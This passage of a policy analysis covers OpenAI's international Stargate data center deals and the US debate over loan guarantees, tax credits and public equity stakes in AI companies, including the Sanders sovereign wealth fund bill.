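The first phase is still going ahead, with some extra protection. In late October, the first 200 MW was still due before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). That is 4% of the planned campus. OpenAI has since signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round.

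### Norway and the United Kingdom

In Europe the owners were private and governments contributed much less. Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, was to be a 230 MW site at Narvik. Nscale, a London data center company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, would each own half, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. Each committed about $500 million to a first phase of 20 MW, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway*. OpenAI welcomed the chance to rent some of the chips as an "initial offtaker".

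The Norwegian government was not a partner. OpenAI planned to talk to officials about the use of AI, and the two owners promised to work on priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers.

OpenAI never signed for capacity at Stargate Norway. It had wanted about half the site, Quartz (2026) reported, but Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent more than 30,000 chips there instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft's rental starts in 2027. Nscale now manages the project alone, according to ICTbusiness' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*. Norway still gets its data center, but it is unclear how much capacity Microsoft will leave for the start-ups.

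The British government did slightly more. It signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025. One of the sites, Cobalt Park in north-east England, was to be in an AI Growth Zone, an area the government sets aside for AI data centers. Nscale would again provide the capacity. OpenAI said it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later.

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former head of the UK Treasury, to run OpenAI for Countries, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Less than four months later it paused its Stargate UK data center project. OpenAI blamed regulation and the cost of energy in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The regulatory concern was mainly copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI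 ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Bloomberg also pointed to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before going public.

The plans may never have been far along. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, wrote that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

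In Norway and Britain OpenAI was the buyer, and it did not make the kind of purchase commitment it had asked of governments in its Blueprint. Neither government seems to have paid for any machines, so neither had much to lose when OpenAI withdrew, but they also had no way to hold it to the plan.

### "Democratic AI" and its critics

OpenAI says the program will spread "democratic AI", under which, for example, people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. In OpenAI's June paper, he described China as making real progress toward leading in AI by 2030. He wanted the United States and its allies to use the demand for data centers to spread their own version first.

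Few countries can develop a frontier model, so most will have to get one from abroad, and they have reason to care which government can put pressure on the supplier. But Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) raised the possibility that the choice is a "false binary". A country could, for example, use several suppliers so that no single one could cut it off.

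The choice of the UAE as first partner fits awkwardly with OpenAI's promise to prevent governments from using AI to amass control. The company OpenAI partnered with there is controlled by the country's national security adviser. Schaake pointed out in the Financial Times that Freedom House scores the UAE at 18 out of 100 and rates it "Not Free", and that the US State Department has documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there.

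OpenAI has responded with rules on what its models may do. In October 2025, its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave, ruled out mass surveillance, persecution and eroding participation in civic processes, wherever the models run (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI added that a localized ChatGPT may differ in language or tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts. If local law requires ChatGPT to omit information, it will tell the user in each affected answer what kind is missing and why.

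These rules deal better with propaganda than with censorship. If an Emirati user asks about a jailed critic of the government and local law forbids an answer, the user learns that information is missing but does not receive it. OpenAI also promises this notice only in products it provides directly to consumers. It encourages developers and organizations to give notice too but does not require it, so a ministry that built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models might give none.

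OpenAI later published principles for its national security work with governments, titled *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. It conceded that putting powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power, and wrote that its partnerships should strengthen the institutions that hold governments to account. OpenAI justified the work by arguing that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people, which leaves open what it should do for undemocratic governments.

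Schaake's other objection is about dependence, and it applies to democracies too. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions, and Ukrainian officials lost satellite images from an American company while Washington was pressing them to negotiate. Schaake expects the United States to have far more leverage if it can switch off a country's AI. (Schaake also wrote that OpenAI would own everything down to the data centers, which has not happened in Norway or Britain, but OpenAI does not need to own the building to withdraw the model.)

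OpenAI's rules do not help here, because OpenAI can enforce them only if it is able to refuse service to a foreign government, and the US government might order it to use that power against a country that has followed the rules.

### State-backed and co-funded alternatives

A government that wants more control can back a company that owns data centers. Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of them. It was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The state's backing gives the government some influence over the machines, but the fund stands to lose money if the data centers don't attract tenants.

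The European Union plans to build AI gigafactories, very large data centers that public bodies and private consortiums would pay for together. OpenAI does not object to the public funding. Lehane urged the European Commission and member states to be ambitious about the gigafactories, and OpenAI submitted expressions of interest in joining the consortiums, saying the projects could provide "sovereign compute capacity". If it joined, OpenAI would be using a partly public data center rather than handing its own data centers to a government.

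If OpenAI withdrew from a publicly co-owned gigafactory as it did from Narvik, European taxpayers could bear part of the loss, a risk that Norway's taxpayers avoided. In exchange, a public co-owner could bargain for a fixed share of the computing time for its researchers. It would still depend on OpenAI for OpenAI's models, but with enough votes it could have another company's model run on the same chips.

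## Loan guarantees, equity stakes and calls for public ownership, October 2025 to November 2026

European taxpayers may share the risk of data centers that OpenAI uses. A dispute broke out in the United States in the autumn of 2025 over how much of the risk of such data centers OpenAI wanted taxpayers there to carry.

### The letter of October 2025

On 27 October, Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's latest requests to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. Most of the letter's eleven pages deal with power lines, training for electricians and security reviews. Two requests near the front caused the trouble, and they would help different companies in different ways.

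The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit lets a company subtract 35% of its investment in a chip factory from its tax bill. Lehane wanted Congress to extend the credit to the factories' suppliers, to makers of transformers and AI servers, and to AI data centers. Data centers would probably be the most expensive addition. If the credit covered the entire $53 billion projected cost of the Shackelford County campus, the treasury would forgo about $18.5 billion on that site alone. The credit would go first to the owners of the buildings and chips. OpenAI usually owns neither, though its landlords would presumably pass on some of the saving through lower rent.

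The other request was for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers. Lehane wanted this aid for producers of copper, electrical steel and rare earths, where China distorts the market, and for makers of grid equipment such as transformers and switchgear. Critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive, and Lehane thought direct funding could cut the wait for grid components to months. This part of the letter doesn't mention guarantees for data centers. Anthropic had asked for similar help for transformer makers in July.

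Lehane also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and government partners would set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. The plan relied on private capital, but Lehane did not say who would own the buildings or the chips.

### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. When the interviewer asked what a government could do, Friar mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). Asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly", but added that there was nothing to announce.

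Friar gave two reasons for wanting a guarantee. It would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same assets. To illustrate the second effect with invented numbers, suppose lenders will advance only $6 billion against $10 billion of chips, because chips lose value quickly, and shareholders must provide the other $4 billion. If a federal guarantee persuades lenders to advance 90% of the price, the same $4 billion from shareholders can buy $40 billion of chips, with taxpayers guaranteeing the $36 billion of debt.

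Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The intended point was that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which government and business have to build together.

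The next day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted federal guarantees for its data centers, in a post covered in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said that if OpenAI made bad decisions and could not fix them, it should fail, and other companies would carry on. He made an exception for chip manufacturing, where OpenAI had joined federal efforts to expand American production. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also rejected the idea of a federal rescue.

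Critics soon found the October letter. The AI commentator Gary Marcus and others argued that it contradicted Altman, because Lehane had asked for loan guarantees nine days before Friar spoke. Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole sector and did not cover OpenAI's own data centers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025).

Altman is right on the narrow point of guarantees. Lehane asked for them for manufacturers, and Altman disclaimed them for OpenAI's data centers, so both statements can be true. But OpenAI did want public money for data centers, contrary to what some readers may have inferred from Altman's post, because Lehane asked for a tax credit for them. A tax credit is a subsidy, and in one respect it is more expensive than a guarantee, since it costs taxpayers money even when a project succeeds, while a guarantee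 costs them money only if the borrower fails.

OpenAI had used the word "backstop" before Friar did. In its November 2024 infrastructure plan, the company proposed "government backstops" for energy projects (OpenAI, 2024), and it used the term more broadly in the Blueprint two months later. Friar applied the term to chips, which may have been a mistake.

The Decoder also argued that guarantees for a whole sector would shift risk onto the public and help a dominant company like OpenAI the most. A maker of electrical transformers that expands to meet AI demand is most likely to default when that demand collapses, which is when OpenAI would be in trouble too. Taxpayers would then lose money on the guarantees to suppliers, even if the government had never guaranteed OpenAI's debt.

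### Government-owned compute beside the companies' own

In the same post, Altman endorsed a form of public ownership, writing that it might make sense for governments to be "building (and owning) their own AI infrastructure", as long as the gains also went to them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Altman called this a strategic national reserve of computing power. Cheap government loans could help fund it, provided the public got the benefit.

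OpenAI was planning about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure over eight years. The government's machines would be additional, and Altman was not offering to hand over any of the company's data centers. In the post, he also blurred the difference between governments owning machines and buying computing time. He imagined governments taking "offtake" of a lot of computing power, as CIOL quotes it, which would not make them owners of the machines.

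Five months earlier, OpenAI had proposed only that the government buy access to compute. Under its American AI Leadership Reserve of June 2025, the government would sign long-term contracts for compute, much like the decades-long power contracts for Stargate projects. These contracts would reassure investors, including foreign funds with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest. As with other purchase commitments, the companies would keep the machines and any gain in their value, while the government would lose money if the price of computing fell. A government that owned the machines would also bear that loss, but it would benefit if the price rose.

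OpenAI compared the reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. The comparison is weak on one point, because oil keeps for decades underground, while unused computing time can't be saved and chips go out of date in a few years. A compute reserve therefore has to be in use most of the time, and someone has to keep buying new chips for it.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, after the New York Times reported that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. Lehane (2026) told the leaders of Congress that national security work needs "strategic compute" that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". The government could get that control through ownership or a strict contract, and Lehane left the choice to Congress and the administration.

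Lehane's example was Venado, a supercomputer at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers used it to run o3, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, for national security research. The government owns the machine and decides who works on it, while OpenAI supplies the model. Venado is therefore an example of publicly owned compute that a frontier company openly praises.

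These government projects are much smaller than a frontier data center. Venado ran a finished model for government researchers, which takes far less computing than training such a model or serving hundreds of millions of people. The $9 billion for the spy agencies is only about a sixth of the projected cost of the Shackelford County campus. Lehane called Venado an exception and complained that the government had underinvested in machines like it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such investment, because it can sell its models for use on any government machine able to run them. Los Alamos would still need OpenAI's agreement to get the next model.

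### Shares for the public

By 2026 the debate had shifted from who should own compute to who should own shares in AI companies. Semafor reported that in 2025 Altman had offered to give the Trump administration equity in OpenAI. The idea combined elements of Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, federal investment accounts for children. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version called the Public Wealth Fund. It would invest in frontier AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households.

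On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan, under which the public would own a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies. Altman asked for a meeting that week. He told Sanders that the public should have equity but that 50% was too much, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Sanders wanted that share so that the public would have a say in decisions, and the two did not agree.

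On 5 June President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that under one concept the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He did not say how large the stakes might be. The idea had precedent in his administration, which already held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

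OpenAI's terms became public in July. The company had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, according to the Financial Times report summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The government would pay nothing and would hold the shares through a public wealth fund. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth a one-time sum of roughly $125 each. OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining, according to Tom's Hardware.

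The talks were still very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government had taken its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing chip-subsidy law that does not cover AI developers. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor. The timing supports their suspicion. The White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and a government that owned OpenAI shares would profit from approving their release.

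A free stake could also bring back the prospect of a government rescue, which Altman had disclaimed in November. If millions of households held OpenAI shares in their accounts, a president would find it harder to let the company fail, and lenders might start to count on a rescue. Lichtenberg called a public stake in companies that lose billions "a bailout in a blazer", though that is unfair to a plan in which the government pays nothing.

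Anthropic supports the general idea but has not offered any shares. In its June 2026 economic framework, it proposed expanding the federal investment accounts to all working-age adults and letting equity in AI companies help fund them (Anthropic, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it said it might support sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, though it was less certain about the right answers in that case. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity. The article treats this as a refusal, but the source did not say that Anthropic had refused.

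### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business, so that the public's 50% stake would be in that business alone.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Their duties would include worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the fund's solvency, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need support from other shareholders to pass one.

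Bernie Sanders put the fund's value at $7 trillion. His Senate office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would use nearly all of the $350 billion annual dividend, which Sanders also wanted to help with health care, education and housing. The source of the cash is also unclear, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and companies with losses rarely pay dividends. The fund might have to sell shares every year, giving up some of the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

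Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

Strictly speaking, neither OpenAI's offer nor the bill would put compute under public ownership. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and a joint venture owns the buildings, so owning half of OpenAI's shares would not bring ownership of any machines there. The commission could still use its votes to influence what OpenAI does with the machines it rents, whereas the 5% stake would give the public some money but almost no control.

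### The case for public ownership

The advocates' most serious argument is about control. Sanders argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers warn, a few executives should not decide how fast it develops, and the public must be able to slow it down. Ownership has a practical advantage over regulation because an owner with enough votes can stop a project it considers unwise. A regulator usually has to show that a company has broken a rule, and AI may change faster than Congress can write rules.

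Advocates also say the public has already contributed to AI, because companies trained their models on the work of tens of millions of people and built on decades of publicly funded research. A tax paid in shares would let the public collect its part without requiring companies to raise cash. Supporters writing for the LPE Project argue that such a tax is lawful because in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. The companies would pay in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued another 100 to the public, the existing owners would keep all their shares but own only half the company.

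Researchers would gain most from what supporters call "public AI". *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, defines this as layers of AI that the public provides, owns and operates, including cloud computing, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation. Of the American proposals here, this comes closest to public ownership of compute. A university could use a public data center by right, whereas under OpenAI's Blueprint it would depend on companies giving up computing time.

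### The replies

The companies have written little against public ownership. Most of OpenAI's case comes from Altman's post, in which he argued that governments should not pick winners, taxpayers should not pay for bad business decisions, and the market should deal with companies that fail. These are arguments against bailouts, and they apply to public ownership only if a government would be a worse investor than the companies, which Altman did not try to show.

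A more direct objection to public ownership is that governments may move too slowly for AI. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complained that most papers on the government's role contain misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date, "an eternity in the AI industry". Lockwood works in AI infrastructure but was writing on a personal blog. OpenAI also argues that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to install. Lehane used this as a reason for the government to start securing compute now. Private builders also run late, as Stargate shows, so the strength of the objection depends on how much slower a government would be.

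The companies' position on capital is harder to defend than it looks, because a government can raise the money more cheaply than they can. Friar wanted a guarantee because lenders trust the government more than they trust AI companies. Still, OpenAI's planned $1.4 trillion is far beyond anything Congress has approved for AI, and a government that owned so many chips could lose a great deal if demand fell. The real disagreement is over whether taxpayers should take that risk and, if they do, whether they should also get the profit.

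Some of OpenAI's smaller rivals worry about the effect on competition. David Sherman of io.net, which sells computing through a decentralized network, told Axios that a public stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval" while developers and researchers struggle with high prices and long queues for chips. Public stakes in every large AI company would reduce favoritism among them but could still leave newcomers at a disadvantage.

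The objection about state power comes mainly from outside the companies. Sacks, who had left his White House role by June 2026, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. He extends the warning to public stakes in general (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The danger is real, since a government that controls frontier AI could use it to watch or punish its critics. The Sanders bill guards against this only partly, because the president nominates every commissioner, though from a list that Congress draws up. Private ownership doesn't remove the danger either, since a government can buy the same models or pressure the company that makes them.

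Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thinks the industry is losing this argument. He said in June that executives had brought nationalization closer by boasting that AI let them fire most of their workers.

Anthropic favors government control without government ownership. Its June proposals would give the government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. Under this plan, the companies would keep their machines, profits and losses. The government might still need some compute of its own to run the tests, and in March 2025 Anthropic had asked Washington to build secure systems for that purpose.
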